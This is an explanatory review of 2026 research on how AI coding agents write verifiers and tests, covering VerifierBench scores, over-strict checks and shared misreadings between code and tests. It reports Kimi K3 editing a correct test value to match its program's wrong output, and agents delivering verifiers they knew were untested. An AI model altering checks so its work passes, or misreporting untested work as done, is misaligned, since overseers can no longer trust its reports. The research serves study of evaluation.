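A benchmark's own verifier can be wrong, as OpenAI's audits had shown. Yin and colleagues therefore labelled every hidden solution PASS or FAIL from the task's requirements before running any verifier on it. Then they applied six checks to each task:

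1. The benchmark's verifier must agree with the label on every hidden solution. Where the two disagreed, the researchers went back to the task's requirements.
2. It must return the same result when someone runs it again from the same starting state.
3. Every recorded result must link to the exact solution and version of the verifier that produced it.
4. Two solutions that give the verifier identical information can't have opposite labels.
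5. The hidden solutions must expose a verifier that always returns PASS, one that always returns FAIL, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
6. If someone disables or changes one condition in the benchmark's verifier, as in mutation testing, the result must change for at least one hidden solution.

The researchers started with 267 tasks and removed 45 because of faults in the original benchmarks. These included all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. In 35 of them, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. In another task, the test checked that no alert appeared in a web browser, so it passed if the browser failed to start. The last gave different results for the same solution. The researchers also removed five tool-call tasks whose answer keys contradicted their own rules, and three SWE-bench tasks in which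 a change that did nothing could pass.

This screening is unusually careful, but it can't prove that the labels are right, since a label and a verifier can agree and both be wrong. For example, it would miss an overly strict test, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, if none of the researchers' valid variants failed that test. The scores therefore measure agreement with the verifiers that passed the screening.

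### Scores for 19 models

For each task, Yin and colleagues calculate the share of valid solutions that the agent's verifier accepts and the share of invalid ones that it rejects. They average each share over the 222 tasks and combine them:

score = acceptance rate + rejection rate − 100.

Claude Opus 4.8's verifiers accepted 67.7% of valid solutions and rejected 86.3% of invalid ones, so its score is 67.7 + 86.3 − 100 = 54.0. A perfect set of verifiers scores 100. A verifier that always returns PASS or always returns FAIL scores 0, because it is right about all of one kind of solution and none of the other. A verifier that crashes or runs out of time gets no credit for either kind, so a score can fall below zero.

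All 19 models worked in the same harness, called Pi. These are the results for six of them, including the highest and lowest scores:

| Model | Score | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.1 | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.0 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 53.4 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.9 | 56.5% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.8 | 65.5% | 79.2% |
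| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 10.6 | 21.1% | 89.5% |

Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Across the 19 models, they accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. Crashes explain only part of the low acceptance, because for every model, most of the valid solutions that didn't pass received an explicit FAIL.

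Each model wrote one verifier per task, and the researchers didn't repeat the runs or test the differences for significance. The gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 is much too small to rank them. In a separate batch, GPT-6 Astra wrote a new set of verifiers in Pi at each of two reasoning settings and scored 59.0 and 59.5, about three points below its score in the table.

The kind of task makes a much bigger difference:

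| Kind of task | Valid accepted, average of 19 models | Invalid rejected, average of 19 models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| State | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Code | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

On the state tasks, no model's verifiers accepted even half of the valid solutions. On the code tasks, results varied widely around the average. Kimi K3's verifiers accepted 79.5% of valid changes and rejected 97.5% of invalid ones, while GPT-5.1's accepted no valid changes.

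Kimi K3's 76.9 is a good result, and it is more relevant to whether a coding agent can check code than the overall top score of 62.1. But the repairs are small and in well-known projects, and writing the check is easier for a model that has memorized the original fix, as some had in OpenAI's audit.

### Verifiers that reject everything

A verifier that always returns FAIL rejects every error and every attack, so a high rejection rate alone does not show that a verifier is careful. On the code tasks, 17 of the 19 models, including GPT-5.1, had an attack acceptance rate of 0.0%.

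For each of the nine models with task-by-task records from Yin and colleagues, between 87.9% and 96.0% of false rejections came from verifiers that returned FAIL for every hidden solution to their task. In the separate batch, GPT-6 Astra wrote 222 verifiers in Pi at the lower reasoning setting. Of these, 75 returned FAIL for every hidden solution, and they produced 551 of the batch's 587 false rejections.

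Over all 222 tasks, that set of verifiers from GPT-6 Astra accepted 64.0% of valid solutions and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones. The low acceptance rate came almost entirely from 75 verifiers that rejected every solution and so could not distinguish valid ones from invalid ones. The other 147 worked well, accepting about 97% of valid solutions and rejecting about 92% of invalid ones. If anything, they were slightly too lenient.

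Any correct hidden solution would have exposed each of those 75 verifiers. To run this test, an agent first has to solve the task correctly. If its verifier then returns FAIL, the agent also has to work out whether the solution or the verifier is wrong.

Verifiers can also fail by checking too little. One tool-call task is to change the location in a user's profile. The verifier that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote checked the new location but didn't properly check that the name and email address stayed the same. It accepted all six valid solutions and 12 of the 18 invalid ones.

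*Veritas*, a November 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, found mostly false rejections too. On 33 tasks from a later version of Terminal-Bench, the Veritas system's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The benchmarks' own verifiers more often accepted incorrect solutions. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks with handwritten checks, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a reference solution with a piece missing.

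### A forbidden query and forbidden files

Yin and colleagues studied why verifiers reject valid solutions by reading the code of 16 verifiers that GPT-6 Astra had written for 12 tasks, along with records of how it wrote them. Each verifier imposed a condition that the task didn't require. The researchers picked these verifiers because they had failed, so the cases show how such failures happen but not how common each kind is.

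In one task, a customer service agent at a simulated bank has to submit a credit card application and record a closure reason. GPT-6 Astra, working in Claude Code, wrote a verifier with a list of permitted tools to reject solutions that made unrelated changes. The list left out a read-only query for the customer's past disputes, which the task's instructions include among the available tools. The verifier treated the query as an "Unrelated or unsupported mutation", meaning a change to the data, and rejected all nine valid solutions without running any of them.

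The Django task concerns a fault in how the framework builds certain nested database queries. In Pi, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that rejects any solution that changes a file named `conftest.py`, `sitecustomize.py` or `__init__.py`. This rule guards against cheating, because Python or its test runner loads such files automatically and a solution could use them to interfere with the tests. But Django keeps some of its ordinary source code in a file named `__init__.py`, and the verifier rejected all four valid solutions because they change that file.

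In Claude Code, the same model wrote a verifier for this task that protected the test files, allowed other changes and ran the changed code. It accepted all four valid solutions. Both verifiers rejected all ten invalid solutions, so the ban on `__init__.py` was not needed to reject them. The four valid solutions are slightly different forms of one repair, so rejecting them counts as one mistake rather than four.

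GPT-6 Astra, working in Claude Code, wrote two verifiers for a task on Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Both rejected every valid solution, because those solutions all changed the code for 3D charts, which is in `lib/mpl_toolkits/`. One verifier had a list of permitted folders that left this folder out, and the other rejected changes to any Python file under `lib` but outside `lib/matplotlib/`.

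The professional test that required a helper named `get_annotation` was too strict in much the same way.

### Confirmatory self-testing

The agent that wrote the faulty Django verifier did test it, and fixed a problem with launching other programs, badly formatted patches, and an environment that kept changes from earlier runs. After these fixes, every test gave the result the agent expected.

| Proposed change to Django | Right result | Verifier's result | Tested by the agent |
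|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repair in `query.py` | PASS | PASS | Yes |
| Incorrect repair | FAIL | FAIL | Yes |
| Empty change | FAIL | FAIL | Yes |
| Correct repair in `__init__.py` | PASS | FAIL | No |

Yin and colleagues call this *confirmatory self-testing*. The tests confirm that the verifier accepts a solution the agent has chosen, but they don't check the verifier's other conditions.

More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped. A hundred correct repairs in `query.py` would all pass whether or not the ban on `__init__.py` made sense. Incorrect repairs wouldn't help either, even in `__init__.py`, because they should fail anyway. Only a correct repair in a forbidden file can expose the mistake, and an agent that thinks to try one probably already suspects the ban is wrong.

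Another model, Qwen3.7 Plus, made the same kind of mistake on a task about comparing DNA sequences. The tool for this has an optional argument for the type of mutation, and its description says that the default is "insertion". The model's verifier treated a missing argument as empty text, so it wrongly rejected four of the nine valid solutions, which relied on the default. Every correct call in the agent's own tests included the argument, so the tests didn't reveal the error. Knowing more about DNA wouldn't have helped, because the agent had already been given the default in the tool's description.

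Yin and colleagues suggest tracing every condition back to something in the task, then testing a solution that varies whatever the task leaves open. They haven't measured how much this helps. It is good advice, though the agent still has to work out what the task leaves open. The good Django verifier worked because the agent that wrote it never added the ban, not because of better tests, since that agent also tried correct repairs only in `query.py`.

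Eight of the 16 verifiers, including the one for the bank, never returned PASS for a complete correct solution while the agent was testing them. The bank agent's own correct solution happened not to use the disputes query, but it still failed because the agent had used up its 20 runs in the simulated bank and the verifier could no longer replay the solution. In all eight cases the agent acknowledged that it hadn't finished this testing and delivered the verifier anyway. The eight verifiers then rejected all 72 valid solutions they received.

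### Solving the task first

One agent wrote a successful verifier after doing the task itself, which was to exchange a pair of earbuds for a pair with the right water resistance. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the exchange in the simulated shop, saved the resulting database and had its verifier compare other solutions with it. The verifier correctly judged all nine valid and all eight invalid solutions. In Pi, the same model wrote a verifier that rejected every solution because it depended on replaying an exchange that the model had never managed to run.

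An agent that can't solve a task may base its check on a guess at the answer. *Veritas* describes a task in which the agent must predict certain positions in six protein sequences, and only the exact answer counts. Qwen3.7 Plus, running in its developer's harness, worked out a rule from the training examples and used the rule's predictions as the expected answer in its verifier. The predictions were wrong, so the verifier rejected the only correct solution.

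The same model also wrote a verifier for this task in the Veritas system, which tells agents not to invent an answer. The model planned to solve the problem first but couldn't settle on an answer. The verifier it then wrote checks only the format and whether each listed position holds cysteine, the amino acid found at every position in the training examples. This verifier accepted the correct solution and rejected all six wrong ones, three of which contained no answer. But it would also accept a well-formatted list of the wrong cysteines.

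### More reasoning and different harnesses

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they act. Yin and colleagues compared the low and high settings for GPT-6 Astra and found little difference in the overall score, which was 0.5 points higher in Pi and 1.3 points lower in Claude Code at the high setting. The high setting raised scores on code tasks by 3.8 points in Pi and 1.4 in Claude Code, but lowered them on state tasks by 5.4 and 3.6. On tool-call tasks in Pi, it led to 63 more correct acceptances and 128 more false ones.

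The extra effort did use many more runs in the task's environment. Agents had 20 runs per state or code task for both exploring and testing. In Pi, they tried to exceed this limit on four of 127 tasks at low effort and on 77 at high effort. On 30 of the 32 customer service tasks, the high-effort agents hit the limit before writing a first version of the verifier, so they had no runs left to test it. High-effort agents might do better with a larger limit, or with some runs reserved for testing.

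Changing the harness had large effects in both directions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Claude Code, 12.2 points more than in Pi and the highest of all 36 combinations of model and harness. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 15.0 points in Google's Gemini CLI, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 9.2. All four GPT models that ran in OpenAI's Codex scored 4.1 to 26.6 points lower there than in Pi. The harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and reasoning settings, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

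*Veritas* gives better evidence about the instructions. It measures agreement with the official results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the customer service tasks, agreement was 0.79 with the full system. It fell to 0.25 without the system's nine short principles for writing verifiers, because the agent wrote more conditions and rejected more correct solutions. Repeated runs of two other configurations differed by 0.04 and 0.08, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

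### The same models as programmers and as checkers

VerifierBench doesn't report how well its models solve the 222 tasks, so it can't show whether a model that writes a bad check could have written a good solution. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested several of the same models on writing both checks and solutions. They collected requests for changes from the histories of 140 Python projects. Language models used the developers' tests to write a specification for each request. The tests were hidden from the models being tested and used to grade their work.

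In one experiment, models started with correct, human-written code and had to complete a request. In another, four models wrote a test suite from a specification alone, and the researchers ran it on the developers' correct code.

| Model | Requests completed | Own test suites that passed correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.1% | 55.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.2% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 35.5% |
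| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 30.1% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, so they may overstate how much better these models are at writing code than at writing tests that accept it. The programming figures cover only points in a project that the model had also reached with correct code of its own, which favours easier requests. When Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to work through 20 requests in a row, they completed 69% to 73% of them. The models could also read the project and run its code when programming, but they had only the specification when writing tests, and 11% to 24% of their test suites didn't run at all. In VerifierBench, where Kimi K3 could explore the project, its verifiers accepted 79.5% of valid code changes, so access to the code may account for much of the difference.

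Cuadron and Gupta also had ten models review finished code, which they could read, run and test. For each request, a model judged one correct and one incorrect implementation in separate reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted the correct one and rejected the incorrect one in 18.8% of pairs, although it had completed 84% of the requests when it wrote the code itself. GPT-6 Astra did so in 8.6% of pairs. It rejected 58% of the correct implementations and accepted 40% of the incorrect ones. These were hard cases, because an agent had submitted every incorrect implementation as finished.

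## When the code and its tests share a mistake

Most of the errors in VerifierBench were rejections of correct work, and a FAIL at least gives an agent a reason to look again. But if an agent misreads the request before it writes anything, it can put the same misreading into both the code and the tests, and the tests then pass despite the mistake.

Suppose a shop owner wants to refund goods that customers return within 14 days of delivery. The agent overlooks the words "of delivery" and counts from the order date:

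```python
def can_refund(ordered, returned):
    return (returned - ordered).days <= 14

assert can_refund(date(2026, 3, 1), date(2026, 3, 15))
assert not can_refund(date(2026, 3, 1), date(2026, 3, 16))
```

The tests try the last day that counts and the first that doesn't, so one of them would fail if someone changed 14 to 15 or `<=` to `<`. But the second test requires the shop to refuse a refund to a customer whose parcel arrived on 8 March and who sent it back on 16 March. That customer should get a refund, and the function can't handle the case correctly because it doesn't receive the delivery date.

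Sion and April write S for the specification and Ŝ for the agent's reading of it. The agent writes both the program and its tests from Ŝ, so if Ŝ differs from S, the program can pass every test even though it and the tests both contradict S. They distinguish this from incomplete testing, where the agent reads the specification correctly but tests only part of what it requires.

### How much a pass is worth

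Suppose agents write 1,000 programs, of which 700 are correct, and their tests pass 95% of the correct ones. How much a pass should raise someone's confidence depends on w, the share of wrong programs that also pass:

P(correct | pass) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × w).

| Wrong programs that pass | Correct programs among the passes | Wrong programs among the passes | Chance that a passing program is correct |
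|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 665 | 60 | 92% |
| 80% | 665 | 240 | 73% |

If a program has a 70% chance of being correct before testing, and the tests pass only 20% of wrong programs, a pass raises that chance to about 92%. If shared errors increase the 20% to 80%, a pass raises the chance from 70% to only about 73%, so the tests add almost nothing. Correct programs pass at the same rate in both cases, so running the tests on correct code would not reveal the problem.

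More tests help little when they share the program's mistake. The 80% pass rate among wrong programs could arise if 240 of the 300 contain a misreading that their tests share. Those 240 pass 95% of the time, as often as correct programs, and the other 60 pass 20% of the time, which makes 228 + 12 = 240 passes. If each agent writes further test suites from the same reading, the new suites will gradually eliminate the 60 programs with ordinary bugs, but the 240 with a shared misreading will keep passing as often as the correct ones. The chance that a program is correct therefore can't exceed 700/940, or about 74%, however many suites it passes. If no program shared its mistake with its tests and only 20% of wrong programs passed each suite, passing a second suite would raise that chance from 92% to 98%.

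These percentages are illustrative. No experiment has measured all of them for one agent, but several have measured how often a model's tests miss a fault when the model has seen or written the faulty code.

### Tests written after the code

In 2024, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis found that models tended to write tests for what a program did instead of what it should do. If the program was faulty, showing it to the model made the expected answers in the tests worse. Current agents usually not only see the program but write it themselves, then write the tests in the same conversation.

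In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much writing the code first weakens a model's tests. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten programs for each task in three collections of short Python problems. They kept programs that failed some, but no more than half, of the collection's own tests, and for each task they chose the one whose fault was hardest to expose. Each model then wrote tests both in a conversation where it appeared to have just written the faulty program and in a new conversation with only the task description.

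A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected about 25%. The difference ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini.

In a related comparison, the models were given the faulty code without the earlier conversation. Adding the code to the task description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Removing the description, leaving only the code, lowered it by just another 1.9 points, so the models made little use of the description once they had the code.

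The usual remedies didn't close the gap. When the models reasoned step by step before writing tests, or questioned and corrected their tests afterwards, detection was still about 13 points lower than with tests written from the description alone. With the self-questioning method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but detected fewer faults. The tests written after the code didn't run less of it, since both kinds ran at least 95% of the lines on average.

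The expected outputs are the most likely explanation. Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test used an input on which the faulty program and the reference solution gave different outputs, whether or not the test caught the fault. Tests written from the description used such inputs less often than several other kinds of test, yet they detected the most faults. Those other tests reached the fault but probably expected the wrong output. The researchers didn't check the expected outputs directly, so this is an inference.

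The low rates don't apply to current agents in general, because the tasks were short, the models were not the strongest of 2026, and the researchers chose faults that were hard to find. But even when the models wrote tests without seeing the code, the tests missed about three quarters of the faults. A model that starts a new conversation can't copy its program's behaviour into a test, but it can misread the same sentence again.

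### Forgetting the same cases

In the next experiment, the testers never saw the code. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) used eight small tasks whose short requests left out some rules. One task was to split a sum of money. Its full rules give the spare cents to the first people on the list and require an error if there is nobody to pay. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three programs per task from the request alone. Of the 48 programs, 30 broke at least one rule. One returned an empty list instead of an error when asked to split 10 cents among zero people.

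Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the tests, and Haeri and Ghelichi varied its instructions.

| What the tester received | Faulty programs caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 |
| The request, with an instruction to list the behaviours first | 2 |
| The request, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The request and the full rules as a paragraph | 27 |
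| The request and the full rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

The first three rows show how closely a tester's omissions can match a programmer's. The code couldn't have influenced the tests, but the programmer and the tester had read the same request and thought of the same ordinary cases. Telling the tester to try invalid inputs helped a lot, and giving it the missing rules helped more.

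The programmers don't deserve blame for all 30 faults, because nobody had told them what to do with zero people, and some owners would be happy with an empty list. The experiment mostly shows the value of information that the tester had and the programmer didn't. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs from the list, the tests caught 6 faulty programs instead of 30. When a model derived the rules from the request on its own, it restated the ordinary cases and recovered only part of the benefit. On eight other tasks, where the algorithm was difficult but the request was clear, the models made no mistakes in 45 programs, so neither kind of test had anything to catch.

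A tester who lacks the rules can also invent some. One of three trickier tasks was to convert a positive whole number into a spreadsheet column name, so that 27 becomes AA. Three separate sets of tests, all written by one model without the rules, expected an error for 0, but the reference solution returns an empty string. The agreement between the three sets shows only that the model guesses consistently. Across the three tasks, tests written without the rules failed correct code in 33% of checks, and tests written from the rules never did.

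### Two mistakes by Kimi K3

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* gives examples of agents that built the same misunderstanding into their code and their tests. Six models wrote programs for 17 engineering tasks, such as calculating how a plate bends, and could run and revise their code before submitting it. Of 926 submissions, 249 failed an independent check, and the researchers investigated how the agents had tested those 249.

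In one task, Kimi K3 had to write a program to calculate the stress in a metal that hardens as it stretches beyond its elastic limit. It used the wrong meaning for one of the numbers that describe the material, both in the program and when calculating the expected results for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

In a similar task, Kimi K3's test at first contained the correct stress. The program returned a different value, so the test exposed the error. The agent then replaced the correct value with a calculation that matched the program's output, and only then did the test share the program's mistake. The tests passed, but the unchanged program failed three of the five checks.

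In 71 of the 249 failures (28.5%), the program and the calculations used to check it shared an error or an unverified assumption. In 30 (12.0%), the agent changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to accommodate a discrepancy. Much more often, the tests were too narrow (73.1%) or the checks were too general to establish that the numbers were correct (70.3%). A failure could belong to several categories.

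The 71 cases are 28.5% of the failures but just under 8% of all 926 submissions. Three language models classified each failure separately. They agreed completely on only 104 of the 249, and GPT-6 Astra decided the rest.

### Finding the fault in finished code

A model might do better when asked to find a bug than when asked to write tests. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 173 faulty programs that other models had written for contest problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. To succeed, a model had to write a test, with a valid input and the right output, that the faulty program failed and a correct program passed.

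When the models were told that the program had a bug, they succeeded 61.3% of the time on average, with rates from 26.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 79.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. When they first had to decide whether there was a bug, they identified 71.4% of the programs as faulty and exposed the fault in 49.9%.

Telling a model that a program had a bug helped less when the model had missed the bug on its own. Bansal and colleagues divided the programs by whether each model had recognised them as faulty without being told. When told that a bug existed, the model exposed it 71.2% of the time in programs it had recognised as faulty, but only 33.6% of the time in those it had wrongly accepted. Some bugs are harder to find, but the result also fits the idea that a model can't easily test for a case it hasn't thought of, even when it knows that something is wrong.

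Once the models found an input that exposed the fault, they gave the right output for it about 96% of the time. This seems to conflict with what Konstantinou and colleagues suspected, that wrong expected answers were the main problem. But the tasks were different, because these models knew they were looking for a fault, and contest problems define the right output precisely, so there was less to misread. The faulty programs also came from a mixture of models, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model finds its own mistakes.

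### Programs written by separate people

Having different people write the code and the check is an old idea. N-version programming takes this further by extending the pseudo-oracle to several programs, each written by a separate team, and using the majority's answer. It works best if the teams' programs fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random cases before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the programs were individually extremely reliable,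 but that two or more failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The programmers didn't need to copy from each other for this to happen. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. Two programmers who work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaged over all inputs this is

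E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the rate of joint failure you would get by multiplying the two programs' average failure rates. The variance adds to it whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose half of all programmers fail on the same 1% of inputs and nobody fails on the rest. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Multiplying the rates gives 25 joint failures per million inputs, but two programs will actually fail together on 2,500 on average.

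Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. The researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested one assumption of the method, that failures are statistically independent. Programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and still be more reliable in combination than alone.

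### The experiment again, with agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification and 69 combinations of model, harness and programming language. 48 of the programs passed the first 200 test cases, and 27 of those made no mistakes on the next million. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

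Most of the shared failures came from the same geometric mistake. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains them all. The mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal, and in programs written by different companies' models. In 146 pairs of programs in different languages, both programs failed on at least one input, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

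Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million inputs for one program to 131 for a group. One very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the average would be about 173. Outvoting such a program is useful, especially if nobody knows in advance which one it is. But when two of the three programs made the circle mistake, they outvoted the one that was right.

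Better specifications don't remove the shared mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 models on 224 contest problems, each with a precise statement and one right answer. Groups of three programs from different models achieved 44% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% when one model wrote all three. Changing the programming language helped much less than changing the model, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

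Programs that failed the tests in different ways could also share a mistake. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them ignored how values were arranged on a grid. Nogueira and colleagues didn't include the largest models of the time, and no combination they tried was more reliable than the best single model. Using a second model from a different developer therefore gives some protection against a shared error, but less than one might expect.

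### A verifier in a fresh conversation

A verifier can concentrate on what might go wrong without writing the whole program again. Sion and April tested whether a separate verifier improves on the tests an agent writes for its own code. They registered their two main hypotheses before the experiment, so they couldn't choose the comparison after seeing the results.

Sion and April used three small services, which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, which took no other part in the main experiment, wrote the second and third services and their faults. Each of the 46 planted faults was a small change to a correct program, and a basic set of visible tests missed the change while a hidden set caught it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service from its specification five times and wrote its own tests. Other agents then wrote tests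 in fresh conversations, and Sion and April counted how many planted faults each set of tests detected.

The last two columns of the table show how many of the 15 finished programs would have failed at least one test, first as measured and then after a correction to the experiment's own software.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught | Programs blocked, as measured | Programs blocked, corrected |
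|---|---|---|---|
| The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the specification | 90.6% | 13 | 6 |
| Fresh Claude Sonnet 5.5, with access to the code | 93.7% | 11 | 6 |
| Fresh Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the specification and then with the code | 95.4% | 14 | 8 |
| Fresh GPT-5.5, from the specification and then with the code | 85.1% | 4 | 0 |

The two-stage fresh verifier caught 95.4% of the faults, and the builder caught 85.1%. The verifier did better on 11 faults and worse on one, and the two tied on the other 34. All the improvement came from the documents and booking services, because on equipment loans both caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

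The verifier from another provider, GPT-5.5, did no better than the builder and worse than the fresh Claude. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester. Their result doesn't show that using a different provider is useless.

The builder's code was correct in all 15 runs, so it contained no misreading for the tests to share. On the documents service, for example, the builder always tied the idempotency key to the user, as the specification required, but never tested what happened when that user started a new session. A later change that tied the key to the session would have passed all the builder's tests. The fresh verifier found what the builder had left untested, but the experiment can't show whether it would have noticed a requirement that the builder had misunderstood.

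### False alarms, and a fault in the experiment

All 15 programs were correct, so every blocked program in the table was a false rejection. Most of these rejections came from a defect in the experiment's software. Programmers often write a test once and have the computer run it with several sets of inputs. The software ran such tests without inputs, so they crashed on every program, including the reference solution. This defect explains 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April first counted as invalid. In one run the builder identified the cause and correctly refused to change its code.

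After the correction, tests that wrongly failed the reference solution were rare, at 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests. Yet the two-stage verifier would still have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs. A small error rate per test can have this effect because one failure is enough to block a program. If each of 100 tests independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

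1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%.

Two of the eight blocks came from tests that required the service to accept passwords containing characters that computers can't encode. The specification doesn't mention such passwords, but the reference solution happens to accept them.

### Where the programmer does make mistakes

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* includes a small trial in which one agent wrote a program and another tested it, on tasks where the code was often wrong. The tester received the task description and a compiled copy of the program, which it could run but not read. It wrote its own tests, sent comments to the programmer, and decided when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as the programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, 79 of 85 submissions (92.9%) were correct. With the roles reversed, 75 (88.2%) were correct. When each model wrote the program alone in a single attempt, GPT-6 Astra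 was correct 82.4% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 87.1%.

These figures, equal to 92.9% and 88.2%, are encouraging, but the model couldn't run its code in the single attempts. Some of the improvement may come from running and revising the program, which one agent can do alone. The trial also used two models, while the comparison used one. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* therefore calls the trial exploratory and recommends comparing the two arrangements with equal computing budgets.

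A separate reader can also help by asking questions before anyone writes a test. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the specification of the documents service. One was whether case-insensitive search should cover letters outside the basic English set, such as É and é. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked only from the specification, it raised this in four of five runs and asked in three of five whether an empty idempotency key is valid. The builder, GPT-5.5 and the verifier that started from the code never raised either point. None of the agents asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents.

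## What an unreliable check does to repair, selection and training

Other steps depend on a check's result, even when that result is wrong. A coding agent rewrites a program that fails, a system that generates 50 programs keeps one that passes, and a company training a model rewards it for programs that pass. A check with given error rates can be useful for one of these purposes and harmful for another.

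### Repairing code that fails a test

An agent repairing its own code gets some feedback that doesn't depend on its idea of the right answer. If it runs the bill splitter for zero people, Python stops with a division error and reports the line. A compiler similarly rejects a misspelled variable. A project's existing tests do contain expected answers, but the maintainers supplied those. When the agent writes a new test, the expected answer is the model's own guess, so if the test fails, either the code or the guess may be wrong.

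Suppose an agent has written this function and three tests:

```python
def days_in_february(year):
    leap = year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
    return 29 if leap else 28

assert days_in_february(2024) == 29
assert days_in_february(2023) == 28
assert days_in_february(1900) == 29
```

The function is correct, but the last test has the wrong expected value, 29 days for February 1900. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so that month had 28 days. When the test fails, the agent sees both numbers. The shortest change that makes all three tests pass is to delete the part of the rule after `year % 4 == 0`. The agent then has passing tests and a function that is wrong about 1900 and 2100. A division error can't cause this kind of damage, because it gives the agent no wrong answer to copy into the code.

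Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured the effect of such repairs on four models from 2024. Each model wrote a program for each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval and revised it up to twice if it failed a test. The tests were either the benchmark's own or ten that the model had written from the problem description. After a failure, the model saw the input, the expected output and the actual output. These are the percentages of programs that passed an extended version of the benchmark's tests:

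| Model | First attempt | After repairs with the benchmark's tests | After repairs with the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 |

The benchmark's tests had an advantage because they probably overlapped with the grading tests. That overlap can't explain why repairing programs using the models' own tests made them worse.

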